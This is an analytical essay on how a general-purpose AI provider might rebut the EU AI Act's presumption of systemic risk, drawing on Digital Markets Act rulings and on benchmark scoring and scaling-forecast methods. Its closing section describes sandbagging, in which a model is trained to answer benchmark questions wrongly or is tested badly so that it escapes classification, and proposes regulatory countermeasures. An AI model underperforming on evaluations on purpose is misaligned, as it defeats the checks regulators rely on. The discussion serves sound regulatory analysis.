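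If the provider releases the model in October without notifying the Commission, and the Commission designates the model the following March, the provider is responsible for every systemic-risk duty it neglected in the meantime. It can start evaluating the model and reporting incidents, but it can no longer assess the risks before release. The Commission may also fine it for failing to notify. The provider has lost the ordinary opportunity to submit a rebuttal, and it has no express right to request reassessment, because Article 52(5) does not mention designations under Article 52(1).

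A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold must notify the Commission even if it is certain that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Article 52(1) refers to models that meet the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which is having such capabilities, so a provider that sincerely believes its model has none might argue that it had nothing to notify. This defence is weak, because Recital 112 ties the duty to the requirements "that lead to the presumption", and the Commission reads the article in the same way.

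The European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Those powers include demanding documents and access to the model. In serious cases, the AI Office may ask a provider to withdraw or recall the model, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

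The Commission may be less lenient about late notification than about the more complex duties. It allowed time for those when the rules took effect, but it called notification straightforward and wanted it "without any further delay". Providers that on 2 August 2025 were already training or planning a systemic-risk model for later release had only until 16 August to notify.

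## Arguing that the model is not among the most advanced

The more direct of the two rebuttals under Article 52(2) is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite the compute used to train it. The Act covers rebuttals only briefly, in Article 52(2) and (3), but the European Commission explains in its guidelines how it will judge them. The EU courts have also interpreted very similar wording in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's 2022 law on the largest online platforms.

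### Article 52(2), phrase by phrase

The provider's arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated". The Act does not specify which documents this requires or how certain the Commission must be, but an assertion without data would clearly not be enough. The arguments must also "demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risk, which suggests a standard closer to proof than to raising a doubt.

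Under Article 52(3), in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission must reject a provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated "and" the provider "was not able to demonstrate" its point. A provider could argue that rejection requires both failings, so well-documented evidence protects it even if the Commission still has doubts. The Commission would probably answer that evidence is sufficient only if it proves the point, which would make the two conditions equivalent.

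"Exceptionally" could mean that successful rebuttals will be rare, or that they need unusually good proof. Either way, providers are unlikely to succeed with an argument that applies to most models above the threshold, such as that compute is an imperfect measure of capability. If the best models keep improving and the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, most models above it could eventually be ordinary, but their providers would still have to present them as exceptions.

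"Due to its specific characteristics" means the reason must lie in the model, so a provider can't rely on being a small company or on the cost of compliance. The corresponding phrase in the DMA is broader, because it refers to the circumstances in which a service operates. Weak capability is clearly a characteristic of a model, so an argument based on it fits the AI Act's phrase. The argument will be more persuasive if the provider can also explain the weakness, perhaps by pointing to an inefficient design or a narrow range of training data.

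### What to send

When compute triggered the notification, the European Commission allows the provider to contest the resulting presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced. A provider that disproves the presumed capabilities also disproves the systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, so evidence that leaves the question open counts against it.

Providers "should include" what they know at the time of notification about the model's actual or likely capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission "strongly" advises them to add anything else that may affect capability, and gives eight examples. The table lists all nine items, with notes in the right-hand column on how each could help or hurt a rebuttal.

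| Information | Status | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved or forecast capabilities, including benchmark results | Should be included | How the model compares with the best ones |
| Architecture | Strongly advised | Whether the design gets more or less out of its compute than rival designs |
| Number of parameters | Strongly advised | The model's size, which the Commission can use to check the compute estimate |
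| Number of training examples | Strongly advised | Whether the assumptions behind a forecast match the planned training run |
| Data curation and processing | Strongly advised | Whether unusually good data could make the model better than its compute suggests |
| Training techniques | Strongly advised | Whether the model lacks training that improves reasoning, such as large-scale reinforcement learning |
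| Input and output modalities | Strongly advised | Whether the model handles only text while its rivals also handle images, sound or video |
| Expected tool use | Strongly advised | Whether the model can search the web, run code or operate other software |
| Expected context length | Strongly advised | How much material the model can work with at once |

Only the first item compares the model with its rivals directly. The others mostly explain a score or make a forecast more credible. Being limited to text, having a short context window, and lacking tools and reinforcement learning can all make a model weaker than the leaders. But some of these limits are easy to remove. A company that builds on the model can connect it to a search engine, and the provider can add reinforcement learning later, so the Commission may give these limits less weight than one that comes from pre-training.

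Some of the information that providers are advised to submit will hurt their case. For example, careful data filtering may make a provider's model better than others trained with the same compute. The provider should still disclose the filtering, because the Commission can reverse an acceptance that was based on substantially incomplete information.

### A bar that rises with the best models

The European Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, not with a fixed level of capability. Two providers could therefore file the same evidence a year apart and correctly receive opposite decisions. A provider would usually gain by waiting for its rivals to improve, but the two-week deadline prevents that.

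Compute matters again at this stage, because the Commission will consider how strongly it indicates that the model is among the most advanced and how far it exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore in a better starting position than one whose model used 8 × 10^25. A small margin is not enough by itself, since Article 51(2) presumes high-impact capabilities in every model above the threshold.

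A provider can also question how much its compute contributed to the model's capabilities. Suppose the provider used a third of the total to generate synthetic text that it later threw away. It must count those operations, but they are weaker evidence of the finished model's capabilities than the same number of operations used to train it. The Commission has promised to assess any other elements that influence capability, so it should be willing to consider this argument.

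### Which models are the most advanced?

Neither the Act nor the guidelines list the most advanced models or specify their number. The Commission equates having high-impact capabilities with being "amongst" these models, so a provider needs to identify the least capable model in the group, which can be called the reference model. If the provider's own model is clearly less capable than the reference model, the capability argument should succeed.

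Suppose that in March the five best models score 90, 88, 85, 76 and 74 on a broad test, and the hypothetical provider forecasts that its model will score 72. If only the top three count as the most advanced, the reference model scores 85 and the provider's model is 13 points behind. If all five count, the reference model scores 74 and the gap is only 2 points.

On the narrowest reading, a model has high-impact capabilities only if it matches the single best model. The words "match or exceed" give this reading some support, but the definition refers to the most advanced "models", in the plural. The narrow reading would also limit the strictest rules in Chapter V to one or two models at a time.

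On the widest reading, every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as one of the most advanced, so no provider could rebut the presumption. The General Court (2024), the lower of the two EU courts, rejected a reading of the DMA that would have had the same effect. It held that a presumption cannot become impossible to rebut in practice when the law expressly allows rebuttal.

The natural reading lies between these two and covers models that are close to the best. The Commission has not said how close. In the example, the drop from 85 to 76 would be a sensible cutoff, but real results may be spread more evenly.

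It is also unclear whether a model has to match the best ones overall or only in one field. A model could be mediocre at most tasks and excellent at biology. The Act defines systemic risk partly by harm to public health and security, so the Commission could reasonably treat excellence in one dangerous field as enough. A provider whose model has a low average score should therefore report its results in dangerous fields separately.

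### Unreleased models and the word "recorded"

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to those "recorded" in the most advanced general-purpose models. The word suggests that someone has measured the capabilities, but not that the model is on sale. Suppose a rival has published test results for a much better model that it uses only for its own research. If that model counts, the standard for high-impact capabilities rises, and the hypothetical provider can more easily argue that its own model falls short.

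The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model is a reason to leave unreleased models out of the comparison, because it excludes models in research or development that have not reached the market. Including them would also be odd, because if one company had an unreleased model far ahead of all others, even the best model on the market could escape classification.

It is harder to say whether the comparison should include a model that its provider has notified to the Commission but not yet released. The Commission applies the duty to notify to models still in development if they are meant for the market, so it would be consistent to include such a model once it has test results. But those results may be confidential, in which case other providers could not use them as evidence.

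A provider should base its comparison on models already on sale and cite published results for unreleased ones only as further support. It should also include models sold only outside the EU, since the definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced ones without mentioning where they are available.

### The Digital Markets Act version of the clause

Under the DMA, the Commission designates a company as a "gatekeeper" if the company has a significant impact on the EU market, provides a service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach their customers, and holds an entrenched and durable position or is likely to gain one soon.

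The Commission presumes that a company meets each requirement if it reaches certain numerical thresholds. It presumes a significant impact if the company offers the same service in at least three member states and has either €7.5 billion in EU turnover in each of the last three years or a market value of €75 billion. A service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU counts as an important gateway. If the service reached those user numbers in each of the last three years, the Commission presumes that the company's position is entrenched.

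Like the AI Act, Article 3(5) of the DMA lets a company that meets the thresholds present, with its notification, "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate that, exceptionally," it does not satisfy the requirements. If its arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions, the Commission may reject them at once. If they do, the Commission may open a market investigation, a fuller inquiry into the service.

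In its guidelines, the European Commission says it will look for "sufficiently substantiated arguments manifestly calling into question this presumption". The Commission added the word "manifestly", which does not appear in Article 52 of the AI Act. The guidelines also repeat a recital of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) almost word for word in their sentence on the burden of proof. The Commission evidently intends to treat rebuttals under the two laws similarly, so the court cases on the DMA are the best available guide to what it will demand.

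### What ByteDance argued

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and argued that TikTok was an exception. The Commission rejected its arguments without a market investigation and designated it on 5 September. ByteDance sued, and on 17 July 2024 the General Court dismissed the case, *Bytedance v Commission* (T-1077/23).

The court first decided how much proof the law requires. ByteDance argued that doubts, or evidence that was convincing at first sight, should be enough to obtain a market investigation. The court inferred a higher standard from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly". A company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are open to question, but it need not disprove them conclusively. It may use non-numerical evidence that relates directly to one of the presumptions.

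ByteDance then argued that it had little impact on the EU market, because its turnover there was below €7.5 billion. The Commission had dismissed this as irrelevant, since ByteDance met the alternative threshold for market value. The court found this was an error of law, because low turnover could help rebut the presumption in combination with other evidence, though not on its own. The error did not change the outcome, because ByteDance's other arguments on this point all failed.

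ByteDance argued, for example, that most of its market value came from its business in China. The court replied that the threshold concerns the whole company's value, and that ByteDance could use money from China to strengthen its position in Europe. It added that ByteDance had to prove any claim that cultural or regulatory barriers prevented this, and that TikTok's rapid growth in the EU suggested they did not.

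ByteDance argued that TikTok was not an important gateway because the company had no "ecosystem" of connected services like those of Meta and Alphabet, but it had given the Commission no evidence of this. The court considered that ByteDance could easily have listed its services in the EU and explained how they were related, since no one knew them better. In any case, any lack of an ecosystem had not stopped TikTok from reaching 125 million users in the EU and growing to about half the size of Facebook and Instagram.

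ByteDance also produced figures showing that about 82% of TikTok's users used Instagram and 77% used Facebook. But its own data showed that more than 65% of the users of every network it examined also used two others, so the overlap did not make TikTok exceptional. ByteDance had not shown how much time people spent on each network, which would have been more informative.

ByteDance also failed when it argued that TikTok was small compared with its rivals, because a platform half the size of Facebook was still large and TikTok was growing. In court, ByteDance offered new figures that put TikTok at between 5% and 10% of the combined users of nine platforms. The judges refused to consider them because ByteDance had not given them to the Commission. They added that some of the platforms, such as YouTube, were not social networks and did not belong in the comparison.

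The Commission was wrong to call ByteDance's advertising figures irrelevant, but the court upheld its decision because the figures were unrepresentative. The data on how actively businesses used TikTok covered only those that had formally registered, a small share of the total, and many businesses reached customers on TikTok without buying advertisements.

ByteDance also denied that its position was entrenched, describing itself as a challenger. It pointed to users and advertisers who had left, and argued that Meta's Reels and Alphabet's Shorts had copied TikTok and grown quickly. The court observed that TikTok had gained more users than it had lost. Competition from Meta and Alphabet did not help ByteDance either, because both are gatekeepers and the DMA is especially concerned with whether smaller companies can compete. TikTok may have been a challenger in 2018, but that did not rule out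 its becoming a gatekeeper as it grew.

The court also agreed that the Commission could disregard ByteDance's general objections, including the cost of compliance and the claim that designation would defeat the purpose of the DMA. None of them addressed a particular presumption.

AI providers could easily repeat several of these mistakes. A provider might assert that its model is ordinary without testing it, point to a weakness that the best models share, or choose a test that covers only a small part of what the model can do.

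### The appeal

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, which sits above the General Court. The Grand Chamber, which hears especially important cases, held the hearing on 12 May 2026. The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe's top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026) describes the case as the first gatekeeper appeal to reach the Court of Justice. Crofts's *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status* (2026) reports that ByteDance told the judges it only had to "call into question" its status, not disprove it. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small*, ByteDance argues that Article 3(5) contains a harder test for escaping designation and an easier one for obtaining a market investigation, and that the General Court merged the two.

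On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Biondi, whose role is to propose a solution to the judges, recommended dismissing the appeal. The legal scholar Schrepel analyses the opinion in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (2026). Biondi keeps the standard of a high degree of plausibility and explains that the arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". Biondi also calls the General Court's use of "exceptionally" in this context "unfortunate". If a company meets the standard, the Commission must open a market investigation, even though the DMA says only that it "may".

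Schrepel criticises the standard for having almost no precedent. In a collection of 1,061 EU judgments, the phrase "high degree of plausibility" appears only in the ByteDance ruling. The opinion covers only part of the appeal and does not bind the Court of Justice. The Court does not appear to have ruled yet. If it ruled for ByteDance, the Commission would have weaker reasons for demanding so much from AI providers.

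### The services that escaped

In September 2023 the Commission accepted, without a market investigation, the companies' arguments that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not important gateways, although all three met the thresholds. It did investigate Microsoft's search engine Bing and its browser Edge, and decided in February 2024 not to designate Microsoft for either.

Microsoft's figures were much stronger than ByteDance's. Bing had 3.6% of all search activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search, as the General Court noted when ByteDance tried to rely on the same decision. Edge had 5.8% of browser activity and was ten times smaller than Google Chrome.

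The company behind the rival browser Opera challenged the decision on Edge, and the General Court dismissed its action on 2 September 2026. *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-357/24* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the reasons. The General Court held that the Commission was entitled to rely on Edge's low usage and to compare it with other browsers. The Commission could also take into account that Edge runs on Blink, a browser engine that limits Microsoft's independent control over important parts of the product. Microsoft preinstalls Edge on Windows computers and promotes it in other ways, but the court found that this was not enough to make Edge an important gateway.

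A product can pass a numerical threshold and still be so far behind the leader that the presumption fails. Edge had at least 45 million users in the EU, but that was not many for a web browser. An AI provider would make the same kind of argument about a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if the leading models were trained with far more.

Companies have had less success in court. Meta was the first to overturn a gatekeeper designation, according to Harneys' *EU Court partially annuls Meta's “gatekeeper” designations under the Digital Markets Act* (2026). On 3 June 2026 the General Court annulled the designation for Meta's Marketplace service. SCL's *General Court annuls decision designating Meta as a gatekeeper for Marketplace* (2026) reports that the court left the designation for Messenger in place.

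### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference from the DMA is that the AI Act has no market investigation. Under the DMA, arguments that manifestly call a presumption into question lead to such an investigation, and the company may still lose. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the Commission either accepts or rejects the arguments. If it applies the DMA's standard, a provider that shows with a high degree of plausibility that the presumption is doubtful should succeed without further inquiry.

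That may be more lenient than Article 52, which requires the provider to "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk. The Commission could reply that a provider has to do both. A provider could object that "manifestly" is not in the Act and that non-binding guidelines cannot raise the standard of proof. The General Court derived its high standard from "exceptionally" and "manifestly" together, and Article 52 contains only "exceptionally". No court has ruled on these questions, so a cautious provider would aim to prove its case and not merely cast doubt on the presumption.

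The DMA also sets the Commission a deadline. The Commission decided ByteDance's case in about nine weeks, and the General Court partly justified the strict rules on evidence by the need to designate gatekeepers quickly. The AI Act sets no deadline for deciding on a rebuttal, and the Commission may take later evidence into account. These differences weaken the case for holding AI providers to what they could prove at the start. They do not affect the burden of proof, which the Commission places on the provider under both laws.

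The thresholds also measure different things. A service with 125 million users is important to businesses partly because it has so many users, so ByteDance was arguing against evidence that bore directly on the legal test. Training compute is only an input, and a provider can use 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a badly designed training run and end up with a poor model. It can then show test results, which are better evidence of capability than the compute figure. On this point, an AI provider should have an easier task than ByteDance did.

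The provider also has to disprove something different from what a company contesting gatekeeper status under the Digital Markets Act does. One kind of service can have several gatekeepers, and TikTok was an important gateway at half the size of Facebook. High-impact capabilities have to match those of the most advanced models, so a model that is clearly weaker than those does not have them, even if it is useful and popular.

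### The invented model's chances

The hypothetical provider has to file its arguments by 15 March, months before the model exists. Its estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is barely over the threshold, and pre-training accounts for only 9.0 × 10^24 of that, whereas TikTok had almost three times the required number of users. The provider can fairly argue that its compute is weak evidence of frontier capability, especially if the best models in March took more than 10^26 FLOP to train.

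The model would then have used about a tenth of the compute used to train the leading models, much as Edge was a tenth of the size of Chrome. The comparison is rough because a model trained with ten times as much compute is usually better, but not ten times better. The gap in capability may therefore be much smaller than the gap in compute, and the Commission will want to see test results that show how large it is.

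The synthetic data is the weakest part of the case. The provider generated it with a model of 400 billion parameters, four times the size of the new one. If the larger model is among the most advanced, its text could give the new model abilities that training with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would not normally produce. A forecast based on models trained only on ordinary web text would miss this effect, so the provider should base its forecast on smaller models trained with the same mixture of data. It should explain this choice in its notification.

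The outcome then depends on how the forecast compares with the reference model's score. Suppose the provider expects a score of 72 and considers anything from 68 to 76 plausible. If the reference model scores 85, even the best plausible result is 9 points short, and the provider has a good chance of meeting the General Court's standard. If the reference model scores 74, the provider's model could plausibly match or exceed it. The forecast would then only raise a doubt about the presumption, which was not enough in ByteDance's case.

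Before the provider approves its compute plan on 1 March and the two-week notification period begins, it could ask the AI Office which models the Office considers the most advanced. ByteDance had at least four meetings with the Commission in the seven months before its notification. If the AI Office does not answer, the provider can compare its forecast with both a narrow and a wide group of models and explain why the narrow group is the right comparison.

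## Measuring and forecasting capability for the rebuttal

To show that its model trails the most advanced ones, a provider has to measure them all in the same way. The Act refers to "indicators and benchmarks", but the Commission has not prescribed any. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), written for the Joint Research Centre, suggests combining several test results into one score and comparing it with the score of a chosen reference model.

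The method is outside advice, not the European Commission's test. The Commission expects the collection to inform its work on the Act, but the study does not represent the Commission's position. The researchers leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51. A provider can still use the method to organise its evidence, since it needs only benchmark results, which most developers already collect.

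### A basket of benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Hobbhahn and colleagues look for benchmarks that developers generally accept, that test general abilities, and that even the best models have not mastered. If providers run the tests themselves, the questions should be public. As a rough guide, a run should cost at most $1,000 and take one skilled person at most three days.

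The study's example basket contains six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with ten options each. GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour, MATH-level-5 is the hardest of five levels of a mathematics test, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench test models as agents, which use tools over many steps to repair software or build machine-learning systems. The worked example uses only the first four benchmarks, so its formula doesn't cover agent work.

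The researchers would test models in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing, because the regulator would assume that it lacks high-impact capabilities. The next stage applies cutoffs of 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. Only models that pass both stages would take the remaining tests and receive an overall score. The percentages are illustrative and fit the study's example, in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, marks the edge of the advanced group and scores just above the GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 cutoffs. A stronger reference model would call for higher cutoffs.

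### One score from many

To combine the results, the study uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique. If 33 models take two tests, each model can be shown as a point on a graph, with one score on each axis. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the other, so the points form a long, narrow cloud. The technique finds the line that runs along the length of the cloud, called the first principal component. This line captures most of the differences between the models, and a model's position on it summarises both of its scores. The technique works the same way with four tests.

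Before looking for the line, the researchers subtract each test's average score and divide by the spread of its scores. Otherwise, a test with widely scattered results would dominate. In their data on 33 models, the first component accounts for 69% of the variation in scores, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. They interpret the first as general capability and calculate it as follows:

Score = 2.60 · M + 3.27 · G + 2.30 · L + 1.98 · H − 5.25

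M, G, L and H are the model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, written as fractions (0.75 for 75%). Subtracting 5.25 gives a model with average results a score of zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight mainly because the models' scores on it were closest together, so a difference of one percentage point counts for more. After adjustment for spread, the four tests contribute almost equally, at 23% to 26% each. A simple average would therefore rank the models in much the same way, and the study offers one as an alternative that is easier to explain.

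### The reference model decides the case

Suppose the invented provider's model scores 75% on MMLU-Pro, 55% on GPQA-diamond, 75% on MATH-level-5 and 90% on HumanEval. The formula gives 1.95 + 1.80 + 1.73 + 1.78 − 5.25 = 2.01. The table compares this result with three models from the study and an invented, stronger reference model.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
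|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.99 |
| Invented provider's model | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 2.01 |
| o1-preview | 0.813 | 0.717 | 0.730 | 0.951 | 2.79 |
| o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.11 |
| Invented stronger reference | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 3.64 |

If GPT-4o is the reference model, the invented model is well above the cutoff and the rebuttal fails. With the stronger reference, the invented model is about 1.6 below the cutoff and would have to gain 16 percentage points on every test to reach it. The simple average gives the same two outcomes, with 74% for the invented model, 64% for GPT-4o and 89% for the stronger reference.

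The choice of reference model therefore determines the outcome, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the regulator. They picked GPT-4o arbitrarily to illustrate the method with data from February 2025. By July, they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. Their data includes neither model, but it does include o1-preview, an early version of o1, and the invented model falls short of that too. The researchers propose that the regulator update the cutoff every six months so that it always separates the weakest of the most advanced models from the best of the rest.

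### How far to trust the score

The study tests whether the ranking holds when the data change. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Adding random errors, typically of 5 percentage points, to the scores gives a tau of 0.91. Removing any one benchmark gives 0.91 to 0.93, and keeping only two gives 0.80 to 0.88. The choice of models matters even less. Removing 20 of the 33 at random gives an average tau of 0.98, and keeping only three still gives 0.81.

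These results support the ranking as a whole, but a rebuttal depends on how one model compares with the reference. Mistral Large, for example, scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o's 0.99. Scoring half a percentage point higher on each test would have closed the gap. A provider whose model is that close to the reference can't prove much with this formula.

The data also contain obvious errors. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came 31st out of 33 because it repeatedly ran out of space before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly above o1-preview. That score may be a missing result that the researchers estimated statistically. The formula's weights come from the same table, so such errors affect the formula too. The researchers call the example a proof of concept and want a much more rigorous version before anyone applies it.

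A single number is a reasonable summary of overall ability. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the first principal component explained 79.4% of the variation in scores across a more recent set of frontier models. But an overall score can obscure a dangerous ability in one field, and Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that tests in one field poorly predict ability in another. Common benchmarks also omit some capabilities relevant to systemic risk. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined six benchmarks and found no questions on self-replication or evading human oversight.

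### Saturated tests and newer indices

The study counts a benchmark as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. In 2025 it already described HumanEval as probably saturated and MMLU-Pro as likely to follow soon. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) now names HumanEval as an example of saturation. VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, dropped MMLU-Pro from version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) also removed GPQA-diamond, which it described as saturated. MATH-level-5 cannot have much room left either, since o3-mini scored 95% on it in early 2025.

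Saturation matters less for a provider whose model is far behind. If every leading model scores above 90% on GPQA-diamond, a model that scores 55% is plainly not one of them. Saturation hurts a provider whose model is near the maximum score, because the test can no longer measure how much better the leaders are. In the comparison with the stronger reference, GPQA-diamond accounts for half of the gap and HumanEval for only about 6%.

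A provider could use the current Intelligence Index, version 5.0.1, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It combines nine evaluations and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. It no longer includes any of the six benchmarks in the study's basket. One new test consists of projects that would take a person several weeks, and allows the model up to 500 steps per task. Another, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 difficult questions in many fields.

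The index would be awkward to use as a legal standard. It has changed at least four times in 2026, so even the six-monthly updates the study recommends might be too slow. It also relies partly on private questions, which made up 40% of its weighting in September. Keeping the questions private prevents developers from training on them, but it also means a provider can't run them on its own small models to prepare a forecast. The provider would have to finish the model and then ask Artificial Analysis to test it.

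The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, deals better with changing benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the underlying formula:

score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. A computer program finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the known results. Models can then be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models have results linking those benchmarks.

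Epoch AI currently applies this method to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, and requires at least four results for each model. The benchmarks include GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and much harder ones, so the invented provider's older results would still be usable. In the original study, the method predicted scores well on benchmarks with plenty of data. Its main weakness is again that it reduces capability to a single number, so a specialised model can get a low score despite being excellent in its field.

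A provider could also use the index to express a capability gap as time. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the best models were gaining 0.55 units of capability a year, so a model 0.55 units behind the leader would be about a year behind. The ten best models at the time were within about 0.2 units of one another, or four to five months. A provider whose model is a year behind could argue that it is clearly outside this group, although no rule sets how many months are enough. Epoch AI's published index uses a different scale from the 2025 estimate, and its past values change as new results arrive, so the provider should state which version it used and when.

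### Forecasting before training

Because the hypothetical provider files in March, its four scores are forecasts. The guidelines mention "scaling analyses" as a possible basis for such forecasts. In a scaling analysis, a developer trains several small models in the same way, plots their results against training compute, and extends the curve to the planned model.

This works well for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but less well for benchmark scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found no predictable relationship between scale and task score in most cases. Scores could stay flat and then jump, or fall as models grew. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. A provider should therefore first show that its chosen benchmarks scale predictably.

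On suitable tests, forecasts can be accurate. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used this formula:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing, and C is training compute. The researchers fit A and α separately for each benchmark. They used models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2 percentage points over 12 benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on an easy science test to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

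To match that step of 6.7, the invented provider's largest trial model would need about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly 15% of the 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP used in the main pre-training run. Smaller trials would take less compute but make the forecast less certain. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that, for its models and benchmark, forecasts were useful when the trials included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. For the invented model, that is 9 × 10^22 FLOP.

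The trial models must resemble the planned one in more than their data mixture. The formula above assumes a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, which was 20 in the main experiments, but the invented model's ratio is 150. The provider should use the second formula from Krajewski and colleagues, which treats parameters and tokens separately. They tested it on ratios up to 160, with an average error of 1.8 points.

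Scores on hard tests are more difficult to forecast because small models get almost everything wrong, which leaves no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving the models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution, so that even a weak model gets some answers right. The researchers measure how accuracy rises with model size and the amount of hinting, and use the combined trend to predict how a larger model will do without hints. On GSM8K and two much harder tests, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the median error fell from 21 percentage points with a standard forecast to 4.3 with hints.

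In one experiment, researchers predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23 FLOP from models trained with at most a thousandth of that compute. The large model scored 25.9%. The hinted forecast was within 3 points of that score, while the standard forecast was 13 points too low. A provider relying on the standard method could underestimate its model's capability in good faith.

Errors of this size could change the outcome for the invented provider. If all four forecasts were 4.3 points too low, the model would score about 2.4 on the study's formula, still clearly below the stronger reference at 3.64. If they were 21 points too low, with HumanEval capped at 100%, it would score 3.9 and exceed the reference. The larger error is less likely on tests where small models already get some answers right, but those tests are also closer to saturation, so the provider faces a difficult choice.

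Other methods also reduce the error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict how scores develop, and reported an average error of 2.0 points on 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for conventional curves. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that most forecasting methods need either a family of models trained at several sizes or benchmark results from many comparable models. A provider with a completely new architecture may have neither.

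Post-training, in which developers teach a pre-trained model to follow instructions and reason, is another source of error. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the highest scores that models reach in practice after this stage. Models that had only been pre-trained were already close to that limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it in difficult mathematics. A forecast that leaves out post-training will therefore underestimate the finished model's capability, which helps the provider's case and should make the Commission suspicious.

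The same estimates provide a quick check on a forecast. With 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, the attainable scores were about 56% on MMLU-Pro, 42% on GPQA and 54% on MATH-level-5. The invented model uses nine times as much compute, so its forecasts of 75%, 55% and 75% are at least plausible, although test conditions differ. A forecast of 45% on all three would need an explanation. The attainable mathematics score kept rising at the same compute as training methods improved, so a forecast based on old trial models may be too low.

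### The incentive to score low

Developers normally want high benchmark scores, but a provider making a rebuttal benefits from low ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish between making a model worse at the tests and testing a capable model badly. A provider could do the first by training the model to give wrong answers to the benchmark questions, and the second by choosing poor instructions, cutting off long answers or withholding tools. Even an accidentally low score can matter. With its result of 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-R1 would have failed the first step of the screening and escaped further tests.

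The stepwise approach makes cheating easier. With GPT-4o as the reference, the hypothetical provider would have to lower its model's GPQA-diamond score by 31 percentage points to bring the overall score below the cutoff. To fail the first step, the model would only have to score a little over 10 points lower on MMLU-Pro. A regulator could reduce this risk by running at least one other test on any model that narrowly fails the first step, especially if its training compute is above 10^25 FLOP.

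The study proposes barring providers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. The regulator would specify how to run each test, including the instructions and the number of attempts. It could also keep some questions secret, because a model trained to fail the public questions might do much better on the secret ones. If the regulator got substantially better results with the methods the provider claimed to have used, the regulator's results would prevail.

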